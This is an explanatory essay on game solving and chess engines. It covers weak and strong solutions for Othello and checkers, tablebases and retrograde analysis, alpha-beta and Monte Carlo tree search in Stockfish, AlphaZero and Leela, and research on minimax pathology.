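Researchers distinguish three degrees of solution for such games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes an ultra-weak solution as one that gives the result of perfect play from the starting position but no way to achieve it. Hex has such a solution for boards of every size. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then use that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the first player must be the one with a winning strategy. Like Zermelo's theorem, this proof doesn't show where to play.

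A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position with a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution covers every position that can arise, including those reached only through bad play.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Perfect play leads to a draw. Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ games. Takizawa claims to have weakly solved it, also with a draw as the result.

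His method shows how a proof can leave most consequences unexamined. If a player has a move that guarantees a draw, and the proof requires only a draw from that position, the program can skip the player's other moves. It still has to check the opponent's replies, since any of them might refute the move. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, after removing mirror images, and found 2,587 whose values would together prove that the game is a draw. To settle those, he used a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program, to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, which is less than one for every billion positions in the game.

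The blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned soon afterwards that nobody had refereed or independently verified Takizawa's work. In a forum thread, Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, looked at the modified code and approved the changes (*Othello is solved (weakly)*, 2023). His review is reassuring about one part of the calculation, but it isn't a replication. Takizawa thought a hardware error was very unlikely to overturn the result, and he published the data and programs so that others could check them.

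His program never loses, but he doesn't guarantee that it will win when the opponent blunders, because the blunder may lead to a position whose exact value wasn't needed for the proof. In *Semi-Strongly solved*, Takizawa (2024) therefore proposed a solution that covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player always moves correctly. He found one for Othello on a 6-by-6 board. When he tried to list every reachable position on that board, as a strong solution requires, he ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions. A player who always moves correctly doesn't need most of that list, because it includes positions that arise only after both sides have made mistakes.

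### Working backwards from checkmate

Chess has strong solutions only for positions with few pieces. A tablebase is a stored table of the exact result of every such position under perfect play. The table for the counter game started from zero counters and worked upwards. Chess is harder to put in order, because pieces can move away and come back. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, explain the standard method, called retrograde analysis. In chess it goes like this:

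1. List every position with the chosen pieces, and record how many legal moves the player to move has in each.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move, at a distance of zero.
3. Take a lost position and find all the positions from which a single move leads to it. The player to move in any of these can win by making that move, so mark them as won, at a distance one ply greater.
4. Take a won position and find the positions one move before it. A player who moved from there into this position would be handing the opponent a win, so cross that move off his count. When a position has no moves left on its count, mark it as lost.
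5. Continue in order of distance until there is nothing left to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the builders need the tables for fewer pieces first. Promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn, so for each number of pieces they start with positions with no pawns, then do those with one pawn, and so on.

Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, which is about 90 times as many. A complete eight-piece set is expected to take up over 700 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*.

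In February 2026, Lichess announced a partial eight-piece set that Marc Bourzutschky had computed. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so Bourzutschky could leave out most of the other eight-piece endings. The set contains only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. Lichess regards a full eight-piece set as "not on the horizon", though Bourzutschky has finished some similar nine-piece tables.

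The seven-piece tables have about one entry for every 2 × 10²⁸ of Shannon's positions. But within their range, they are as close as anyone has come to complete knowledge in chess, and they make it possible to test the claim that such knowledge determines which move to choose.

### Won positions that never become wins

Suppose White has a king and a rook against a lone king, and uses a table that lists each position only as a win, a draw or a loss. Almost any move that keeps the rook safe leads to another won position. White can move the rook one square along an empty row and then back on the next turn, and the table lists a win both times. He can repeat this until the game is drawn, without making a move that the table marks as a mistake. Gévay and Danner note that picking at random among the winning moves doesn't really help, because the game may then go on for far too long.

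The usual solution is to also store the distance to the win, which retrograde analysis produces anyway. If White always moves to the won position with the smallest distance, the distance falls with every ply, whatever Black does. Because the distance is a whole number, it must eventually reach zero, when White gives checkmate. With a king and rook, White needs at most 16 moves.

Zermelo had been more interested in this question than in the theorem that made him famous. He claimed that a player with a won position never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that if a position came up twice on the way to the win, the player could play the first time as he would the second time, and win sooner. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that the opponent might not reply in the same way. Kalmár later proved the claim by showing that a player who can force a win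 can do so without repeating a position.

The distance a table stores also matters. If it counts moves to checkmate, the shortest route may include more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the opponent can then claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Other tables count moves to the next winning capture or promotion. *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on chess.com, mentions a seven-piece ending that takes 517 moves by this measure and 545 to checkmate. The seven-piece tables on Lichess count moves to the next capture or pawn move and take the fifty-move rule into account. Lichess describes this as the only one of the three measures that reliably avoids a draw under this rule where possible, although it can recommend pawn moves that look odd to people.

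The player who shuffles his rook is much like Professor Procrastinate. "Win" in the table means that White can force a win if he plays well from then on, just as the professor can accept the invitation and then write the review. It doesn't mean that White will win after this move, given how he will in fact continue. The formal claim was about what would in fact happen if the agent took a, which is what o(a) stood for, so the shuffling player is not a counterexample to it. He knows what he could achieve from each position but lacks a plan for achieving it.

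### Draws against someone who makes mistakes

If the best available result is a draw, several moves may lead to it, and the table ranks them equally, which is correct against a perfect opponent. Shannon wrote that for the players of game theory, who can calculate without limit, "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one", and a desperate draw is likewise as good to them as a comfortable one. But against a person, one drawing move may be better than another because it sets problems that he is likely to get wrong.

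Gévay and Danner encountered this problem in nine men's morris, a board game in which players capture stones by making rows of three. Ralph Gasser had shown in the 1990s that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that chooses arbitrarily among the moves with the best guaranteed result tends to drift into positions where it has to play precisely and its opponent does not. Its table of solved positions lets it hold the draw, but it also draws many games against novices whom a good human player would beat.

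One remedy is to count the opponent's safe replies, but this ignores how hard they are to find. Suppose two moves both keep the game drawn, and the opponent has ten replies to each. Nine of them hold the draw after the first move, and only one does after the second. An opponent who replied at random would go wrong 10 per cent of the time after the first move and 90 per cent after the second. But if the only safe reply is to recapture a queen, almost everyone will find it. Black also had only one move that drew in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. It was a bishop move into the corner, and according to Lichess it took analysts about thirty years to establish convincingly that nothing else drew.

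Other programmers have let an ordinary chess-style search choose among the moves that are acceptable according to the table, or have tried to learn a particular opponent's habits. Gévay and Danner changed the retrograde analysis so that it sorts draws into better and worse across the whole game. This improves a program's chances against fallible opponents, but it depends on an assumption about which positions they find difficult. Difficulty depends on the people playing, so nobody can derive it from the rules of the game, however much computation they have.

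If the player knew how his opponent would answer each move, the drawn moves would no longer be equally good. Some would lead to wins and others to draws, and according to the formal claim he should choose one that wins. So a tablebase does not contain complete knowledge of consequences, even where it contains everything that follows from the rules. As long as the player chooses among drawn moves and keeps using the table, a wrong guess about his opponent can at worst leave him with a draw instead of a win.

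## How does a chess program choose when it sees only part of the game?

A chess program follows each line of play for a limited number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and then estimates how good the resulting position is. It treats these estimates as if they were results and works back from them by minimax, much as Ann worked back from the end of the counter game. If V(s, d) is the value of position s to the program when it can look d plies further, the rule is:

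```
V(s, d) = the result of the game       if the game is over in s
          e(s)                         if d = 0
          the largest V(s′, d − 1)     if it is the program's turn
          the smallest V(s′, d − 1)    if it is the opponent's turn
```

Here s′ is any position reachable from s in one legal move. The evaluation function e is a formula or network that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. The program picks whichever of its moves leads to the position with the largest V.

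Because of the second line, the program mostly predicts what an estimate will be several plies later, instead of how the game will end. Without that line, it would have to do the full lookahead, which nobody can carry out in chess. The proof that some option is at least as good as all the others still works, but it now shows only that some move's estimate is at least as high as the rest. The program also assumes that its opponent will choose replies by the same estimates, which is false if the opponent judges positions differently.

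If the evaluation e were always right, the program would need to look only one ply ahead to avoid throwing away a win or a draw. If the search depth d were large enough to reach the end of every game, the program would never use e. Real programs have an imperfect e and a limited d, and programmers can try to improve either.

### Putting a number on a position

Shannon's 1950 paper included a sample evaluation function, scored from White's side. For each feature in the table, the program subtracts Black's number from White's and multiplies the difference by the weight. The score is the sum of the results:

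| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are all weak, so they count against the side that has them. The king gets 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else on the board. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, as if White were three pawns ahead. The goal is to win the game, and the score is useful only because players with that much extra material usually do.

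Alan Turing was working on similar ideas at about the same time. He had no computer that could run his program, so in 1952 he worked out its moves by hand in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and the program lost. The program considered all its own moves and all the replies, then followed captures and a few other forcing moves until it reached a position that Turing called "dead".

Later programs followed the same plan with more features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes Stockfish, a program that won a leading computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up weighted scores for features such as king safety, trapped pieces and pawn structure. Programmers set some of the weights by hand and tuned others automatically. According to the paper,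 Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design.

Shannon doubted that a machine could play well by examining every line to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ positions, and at a million evaluations a second the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move. He preferred a selective program that followed forcing lines a long way and ignored pointless ones. But early selective programs sometimes ignored the best move. By the 1970s, programs that examined every move to a modest depth were doing better, partly because programmers had learned to do this without examining every reply.

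### Replies the program can skip

Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B and looks two plies ahead. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2.

```
Program to move
├─ Move A: worth 3
│  ├─ first reply: 3
│  └─ second reply: 5
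└─ Move B: worth 2 at most
   ├─ first reply: 2
   └─ other replies: skipped
```

The opponent can hold the program to 2 after B, so B is worth at most 2, whatever the other replies are worth. The program already has a move worth 3, so it can reject B without examining those replies or calculating B's exact value.

This method is called alpha-beta pruning, and several people invented it independently in the 1950s and early 1960s. In a deeper tree, alpha is the value the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the lowest value the opponent can already hold it to. When beta is no higher than alpha, the players would never let the game reach the current position, so the program stops searching it. Pruning loses nothing, because the chosen move has the same value that minimax would give it.

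How much the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no value to compare with the 2, and it would have gone through all the replies to B as well as both replies to A. In the worst order, pruning saves nothing. In the best order, with b moves in every position and an even number d of plies, the number of end positions falls from

b^d to 2b^(d/2) − 1

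With 35 moves per position and 10 plies, plain minimax examines 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, end positions. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering examines 2 × 35⁵ − 1, or about 10⁸. At a million positions a second, minimax would take 87 years and alpha-beta less than two minutes.

The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. The program has to consider all its own alternatives but only one reply to each move it rejects, so only about every other ply branches fully. Takizawa skipped moves in the Othello proof for much the same reason. The growth is still exponential, and even with perfect move ordering, a complete game of 80 plies would leave about 10⁶² end positions.

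Ordering the moves perfectly would require already knowing the best ones, which the search is meant to find. Programs get close to perfect ordering by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and using the results of each search to order the moves for the next. They try captures early because a capture often refutes a bad move. They also keep a table of the positions they have examined. In endings that a tablebase covers, they can use its exact result instead of an estimate.

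Most strong programs also skip moves that they can't prove irrelevant. Stockfish, for example, may test a position by searching as if the player to move had passed. If the position is still good enough for that player to stop searching it, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well. That assumption would be safe in the version of chess with passing that Shannon imagined, but ordinary chess has positions, called zugzwang, in which every legal move does harm. As Silver and colleagues explain, Stockfish uses simple tests to estimate when zugzwang is likely. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply and forcing moves more deeply. So a present-day alpha-beta program is selective too, and it can miss a good move as Shannon's selective machine might have.

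### Trouble just past the last ply

Suppose the program can use its queen to take a pawn that another pawn defends. If it looks only one ply ahead, it counts the captured pawn and scores the move +1. If it looks two plies ahead, it also counts the opponent's capture of the queen, which is worth 9, and scores the move 1 − 9 = −8. The scores differ for the same position because the first search stops in the middle of the exchange.

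Looking two plies ahead everywhere wouldn't fix this, because the same mistake can happen at the end of any line. A program that looks nine plies ahead may count a pawn captured on the ninth and miss the recapture on the tenth. Hans Berliner, an American computer scientist and chess master, named this the horizon effect in 1973, because the consequence the program misses lies just beyond the depth it searches.

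The usual remedy is to apply the evaluation function only to quiet positions, which have no unresolved captures or checks. Shannon and Turing both recognised the need for something like this. When the program reaches its depth limit, it starts a second, narrower search, called a quiescence search. In a simple version, the player to move can either make a capture and let the search continue or, since chess doesn't oblige anyone to capture, accept the estimate for the current position. After the queen takes the pawn, the opponent could accept a score of +1 for the program but does better by taking the queen, so the program scores the line −8 and looks for another move.

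Quiescence search works well for exchanges of pieces, but many threats involve neither a capture nor a check. For example, a bishop may take a pawn near the corner of the board, and the opponent may then trap it by advancing another pawn. The opponent's king needs two or three quiet moves to reach the bishop and take it. If the main search stops before the king arrives, the quiescence search finds no profitable capture and scores the bishop's side as one pawn up.

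Sometimes a program also makes its position worse by putting off a loss. Suppose it looks six plies ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it first gives up a rook, the opponent takes the rook and then takes the queen on the eighth ply, beyond its search. Losing a rook seems better than losing a queen, so the program gives up the rook and later loses the queen too. The quiescence search may not prevent this. After six plies it is the program's turn, so it can accept the estimate of that position, which still counts the queen.

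Including quiet moves in the second search would make it an ordinary search with a horizon of its own. Even including checks is a problem, because one player may be able to keep giving check for a very long time. There is also no general test for whether a position is quiet in the sense that further search won't change the estimate much, because the only way to find out for certain is to do that search.

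In some positions the estimate stays wrong however far the program can practically search. In a fortress, the side with much less material sets up a defence that the other side can't break, so the game is a draw. Yet every position the search reaches may look favourable to the side with more material. The release notes for Stockfish 18 list better evaluation of fortresses as an improvement, so fortresses were still a problem for the strongest program in the world.

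### How AlphaZero searches

In Go, players surround territory with stones that all have the same value, so a program can't evaluate a position well by counting material. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning methods in games, no scientist found successful hand-made rules for evaluating Go positions. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a program learn to evaluate positions instead, and in 2017 they applied the same method to chess with a program called AlphaZero.

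AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns two things. One is a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player to move, with a loss counting as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The other is a probability for each legal move, which estimates how likely a search would be to choose it. The program uses both in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds its tree by repeating the following steps, each round of which is called a simulation:

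1. **Selection.** Start from the present position. In each position s that is already in the tree, follow the move a for which this sum is largest:

   Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

2. **Expansion.** On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it, with a branch for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** Run the network once on the new position to get v and the move probabilities. If the game is over there, use the actual result.
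4. **Backing up.** Return along the path. Add one to the count of every move on it and include v in that move's average, changing the sign at each ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network assigns to move a, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number that took move a from it. C sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for a move that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried.

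Here is an example with invented numbers, after 100 simulations and with C = 1:

| Move | P | Visits N(s, a) | Average Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.174 |
| Y | 0.3 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.226 |
| Z | 0.1 | 4 | −0.20 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

X has the best average, but the next simulation follows Y, which has had far fewer visits. Suppose this simulation reaches a new reply by the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at −0.8 for the program. Y's average drops from 0.05 to (16 × 0.05 − 0.8) / 17 = 0. Y's sum is then about 0.168, below X's 0.174, so the following simulation goes to X.

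When its time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move tried only once or twice may have a high average by luck. A move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search keeps checking it. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero work, shows the search tree for one position at stages up to a million simulations. The search examined pushing one pawn, but AlphaZero eventually pushed the pawn beside it.

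The words "Monte Carlo" come from earlier programs, which evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaZero instead relies on v, except in lines that reach the end of the game. Like an alpha-beta program's evaluation, v only estimates the consequence that a full search would find.

The estimates do come from real results, but those of earlier games. The network starts with random settings and plays against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. After each game, the training adjusts it to reduce

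(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large settings. Here z is the final result, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave that move. The first part pulls the value towards how the game actually ended. The second pulls the move probabilities towards what the search preferred, so the next search starts from better guesses. The chess version trained on 44 million games in about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate them.

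### Averages and worst cases

In the example, one reply worth −0.8 lowered the average for Y only to 0. A two-ply minimax search would have put Y at −0.8 or lower at once, because the opponent could choose that reply. But the search chooses the opponent's replies by the same formula, from the opponent's point of view, so it favours replies that look strong, as a good opponent would. If the −0.8 reply really is strong, later simulations will follow it more and more often, and the average for Y will move towards its minimax value.

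Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps when a network supplies the estimates. A network may misjudge some positions badly. Minimax picks out extreme values, so one bad error can determine its move, whereas errors in a large average tend to cancel. This is a reasonable explanation of why their search worked, but they didn't test it separately from the rest of the program. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If the network overrates a type of position that occurs in every line, the average will also be too high.

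AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions than Stockfish. In the 2017 tests it searched 80,000 a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and concentrated on the lines that its network rated as promising. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. That score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their scores against each other.

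Critics objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's earlier match against Stockfish, which included a fixed minute for every move and little memory for Stockfish's table of positions. Silver and colleagues then reported a 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, and so examined only about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

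Counting positions understates how much computation AlphaZero used, because each run of its large network took a great deal of arithmetic. AlphaZero also had processors designed for this arithmetic, which Stockfish couldn't use. The matches show that a program can choose very well while examining comparatively few continuations, but not that AlphaZero used less computation.

The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish also didn't settle which search is better. Stockfish's programmers kept improving its combination of alpha-beta search and a hand-made evaluation function. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, though a gain over older versions of Stockfish may not carry over fully to a different opponent.

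### The engines of 2025 and 2026

According to *Stockfish (chess)*, an encyclopedia article, Stockfish in 2020 adopted NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type of network that programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had developed. The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares, and a move changes only a few of them. The program can therefore adjust the sums in the large first layer instead of recalculating them, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor at the end of every line of moves it examines. Stockfish removed the last of its hand-made evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024.

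In 2017, Silver and colleagues noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks couldn't compete with those that used faster, hand-written evaluation functions. Stockfish's later success suggests that slow networks were much of the problem, and that alpha-beta search can work well despite a network's errors if it examines enough positions.

The newest release of Stockfish, version 19, came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's test page for that build. The Stockfish project reports that, in its own tests between successive versions, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17. Version 18 gave the network inputs that show directly which pieces are under threat, and on the best hardware it could search over 500 million positions a second. It also corrects its estimates as it searches: if the search repeatedly shows that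 the network overrates positions with a certain pattern, the program lowers its estimates for other positions with that pattern.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method as free software, has kept the tree search and changed the network. The project's blog describes about two years of work adapting the transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to chess. The resulting network, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and learns, for each position, how strongly each square should affect every other. Monroe and colleagues ran the same search with this network and with an older one of about the same size, in matches of 2,000 games at three speeds. The new network added over 100 Elo points. Since only the network differed, this is good evidence that better estimates improve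 a program that already searches well.

One evaluation with the new network takes about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. Stockfish would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second to evaluate 500 million positions a second with this network, which is more than its processors can perform. Leela can use such a network because it examines far fewer positions.

Stockfish has usually done best in tournaments. It has won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running online tournament, twelve times in a row, according to Chessdom's report on the latest final. It beat Leela in the 2025 final with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, and beat Reckless, a newer alpha-beta program, in the 2026 final by 59 points to 41. Leela had come third in the 2026 qualifying division, with 31 points to Stockfish's 35 and Reckless's 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic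 computer chess shake-up*. But Monroe and colleagues report that Leela won three events with the new type of network, and beat Stockfish in the final of one of them.

These results are weaker evidence about the two kinds of search than they may seem, because Stockfish's networks learn from Leela's. Stockfish's programmers trained the networks for version 18 partly on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the training positions, which number in the hundreds of billions. Stockfish's small network therefore learns to approximate the evaluations of a network that would be far too slow for Stockfish to use during a game.

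Even with a small network, the programmers have to weigh better estimates against deeper search. A change to Stockfish on 19 August 2026 replaced its network with a slightly slower one, so the program examines fewer positions in the same time. According to the programmers' note on NextChessMove's page for that build, the better evaluation outweighs the loss of speed in very long games.

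## Does looking further ahead always improve the choice?

Stockfish's programmers sometimes give up search depth for better estimates. Around 1980, computer scientists Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently analysed simple models of games in which a program chooses worse moves when it searches deeper without changing how it estimates positions, unless it reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this counterintuitive effect game-tree pathology.

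### Beal's model

In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) uses a model to study how much more reliable an evaluation becomes when a program calculates it by minimax from positions a few plies later. In this model, every position is a win for one player or the other and has the same number of moves. The results of neighbouring positions are independent, so a player who learns that one move wins learns nothing about the others. The evaluation function only distinguishes wins from losses, and it is wrong equally often about each.

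Suppose there are two moves in each position, and let k be the share of positions that are lost for the player to move. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, who moves next. For the share to be the same at every depth, k must satisfy

(1 − k)² = k

which gives k ≈ 0.382. The player to move therefore wins in the other 61.8 per cent of positions.

Now suppose that the evaluation function is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A one-ply search evaluates the two next positions, and counts the present position as won if at least one of them looks lost for the opponent. There are three cases:

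| Next positions, for the opponent | How often | True result | The search is wrong if it misjudges | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lost | 0.382² = 0.146 | Win | both | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| One lost, one won | 2 × 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.472 | Win | the lost one but not the won one | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Both won | 0.618² = 0.382 | Loss | at least one | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |

The overall error is

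0.146 × 0.01 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.382 × 0.19 ≈ 0.117

So the program is wrong 10 per cent of the time if it evaluates the position directly, and 11.7 per cent of the time if it searches one ply first. Most of the errors come from lost positions. If the program misjudges either of the opponent's two winning positions as a loss for the opponent, it wrongly evaluates its own position as a win.

After one ply, the program misjudges 19 per cent of lost positions and about 7.1 per cent of won ones. Putting those rates into the same three cases gives the error rates after two plies, and repeating the calculation gives the rates for deeper searches. Suppose the program must choose between a move that wins and one that loses. If it misjudges both resulting positions, it chooses the losing move. If it misjudges just one, the moves look equal, so it picks at random and is wrong half the time. Its overall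 chance of choosing the losing move is therefore the average of the two error rates.

| Plies searched before judging a position | Positions misjudged | Wrong choices between a winning and a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Beal found this disappointing because he had hoped to explain why minimax works. The calculation is correct, so if deeper search does help in chess, chess must differ from the model in some important way.

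### Searching until every move looks the same

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) reports a similar result for trees in which every position with a real choice has m good moves and n bad ones. As the search gets deeper, the chance of a correct choice tends towards m/(m + n), which is the chance of picking a good move at random. This happens because minimax becomes more and more likely to give all the moves the same value, and the program then has to choose between them at random. The theorem covers almost every evaluation function with independent errors, and all but finitely many values of m and n.

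These trees are artificial, but Nau also found pathology in a playable game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of the board is randomly marked as a win for one of the two players. One player cuts the board vertically into b equal strips and keeps one. The other cuts that strip horizontally into b equal pieces and keeps one, and they take turns until a single square remains. A natural evaluation function is the share of remaining squares marked as wins for the player.

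Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared Pearl's game with one that has the same moves but a different way of marking the squares. In the second game, every move in the tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random, and the mark on each square depends on the sum of the values along the path to it. Positions that are one move apart share most of their path, so they tend to be about equally good. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind for every combination of settings. These are the shares of correct choices between a winning and a losing move with five moves in each position and seven plies left to play:

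| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searched five plies did little better than chance. At six plies, the search reached positions one move from the end, where counting squares no longer leads to mistakes. When each position had only two moves, deeper search raised the share of correct choices from 76.2 per cent at one ply to 81.1 per cent at five. Nau proved that, under certain conditions on the evaluation function, pathology always appears once each position has enough moves.

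Part of the trouble is that minimax treats estimates as facts. Suppose a player has two moves, each leading to a position that the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one move wins for the player is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent, but minimax would value the player's position at only 40 per cent. Nau tried combining estimates as probabilities in this way, as Pearl had suggested. This removed the pathology in Pearl's game and gave more correct choices than minimax, but it made almost no difference in the game with similar neighbours. Even in Pearl's game, a program using probabilities won only slightly more than half of 3,200 complete games against one using minimax.

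### Why chess mostly escapes

In chess, two moves from the same position usually lead to positions of about the same strength. Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, argued in 1982 that this similarity explains why minimax works in real games. Suppose the worked example is changed so that both moves in a position always lead to the same result, and half of all positions are lost for the player to move. The evaluation function is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. The error then falls from 10 per cent after one ply to 2.8 per cent after two and 0.3 per cent after four, because the search combines many independent estimates of the same result, and several must be wrong to change its answer.

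In this extreme case no choice matters, because all moves lead to the same result. But Beal found that search also helps in a model where neighbouring positions are only more likely than unrelated ones to have the same result, and that the benefit grows with depth. Nau's simulations also support this explanation, since his two games had the same moves and evaluation function. In real programs the benefit is probably smaller than in the example, because an evaluation function that is wrong about a fortress will be wrong in the same way about all the similar positions nearby.

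Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough to explain why search works, since a player can ruin almost any good position with one sufficiently bad move. He thought search works because such blunders end some lines of play early. If a move allows checkmate in two, the program can find the actual result instead of estimating it. According to Nau, Pearl showed that in one class of games the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply to avoid pathology. That is a demanding requirement, even though evaluations often improve towards the end of a game. When Pearl added endings at random throughout the tree, the pathology disappeared.

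In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko tested these ideas on a real chess ending, king and rook against king. They took a table of the exact number of moves to checkmate in 28,056 positions, added random errors of various sizes, and used the result as an evaluation function for searches of up to 32 plies. Neighbouring positions in this ending are similar, and White has many chances to blunder by losing the rook or stalemating Black. Even so, deeper search did not make the estimates much more accurate, and sometimes made them worse.

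Sadikov and colleagues traced the problem to White's choice of the smallest estimate. When estimates of the time to checkmate are noisy, the smallest is likely to be too small, so the predicted win comes too soon. The opponent's choice of the largest estimate on the next ply doesn't cancel this, because all the estimates being compared are already too small. But an error that is about the same for every move doesn't affect the choice between them. After the researchers subtracted the average error, the estimates got much better with depth. White's play also improved with depth, up to a point, as long as the original errors weren't too large. Searching deeper can therefore make a program worse at predicting how long a win will take but better at choosing moves.

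Mitja Luštrek, a Slovenian computer scientist, argued that the early models went wrong by allowing only wins and losses. Real evaluation functions use a finer scale. One that typically errs by about a pawn will often be wrong about who is winning when the players are nearly level, but hardly ever when one of them is a rook ahead. Further down the search tree, one player has had more moves in which to pull ahead, so the program is less likely to mistake a loss for a win. Beal had assumed that this mistake was equally likely at every depth.

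*Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) uses game trees in which the value of each position is a random number close to the value of the position before it. Luštrek generated up to 10,000 trees for each setting, added random errors to the values at the bottom, and compared the moves chosen with and without the errors. Deeper search led to fewer wrong choices unless he confined the values to a narrow range. To see whether chess resembles the model, he took 450,000 positions that the program Crafty had examined and compared Crafty's evaluation of each with its evaluations of the positions one move later. All but the most extreme 2 per cent of the differences were between about −1.1 and 1.0, in roughly the bell-shaped pattern he had assumed. This doesn't fully answer Pearl, because Crafty's evaluation may hardly change after a move that throws away a win.

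*Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2006) used real numbers for both the true values and the estimates, and again found no pathology. A related model in *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) shows no pathology even when neighbouring positions are independent, so similarity between them isn't necessary. But pathology returns if the scale of values is coarse enough. Each ply of minimax removes some of the highest and lowest values, and after a few plies a coarse scale has only two values left, as in Beal's model. This happens faster when each position has many moves.

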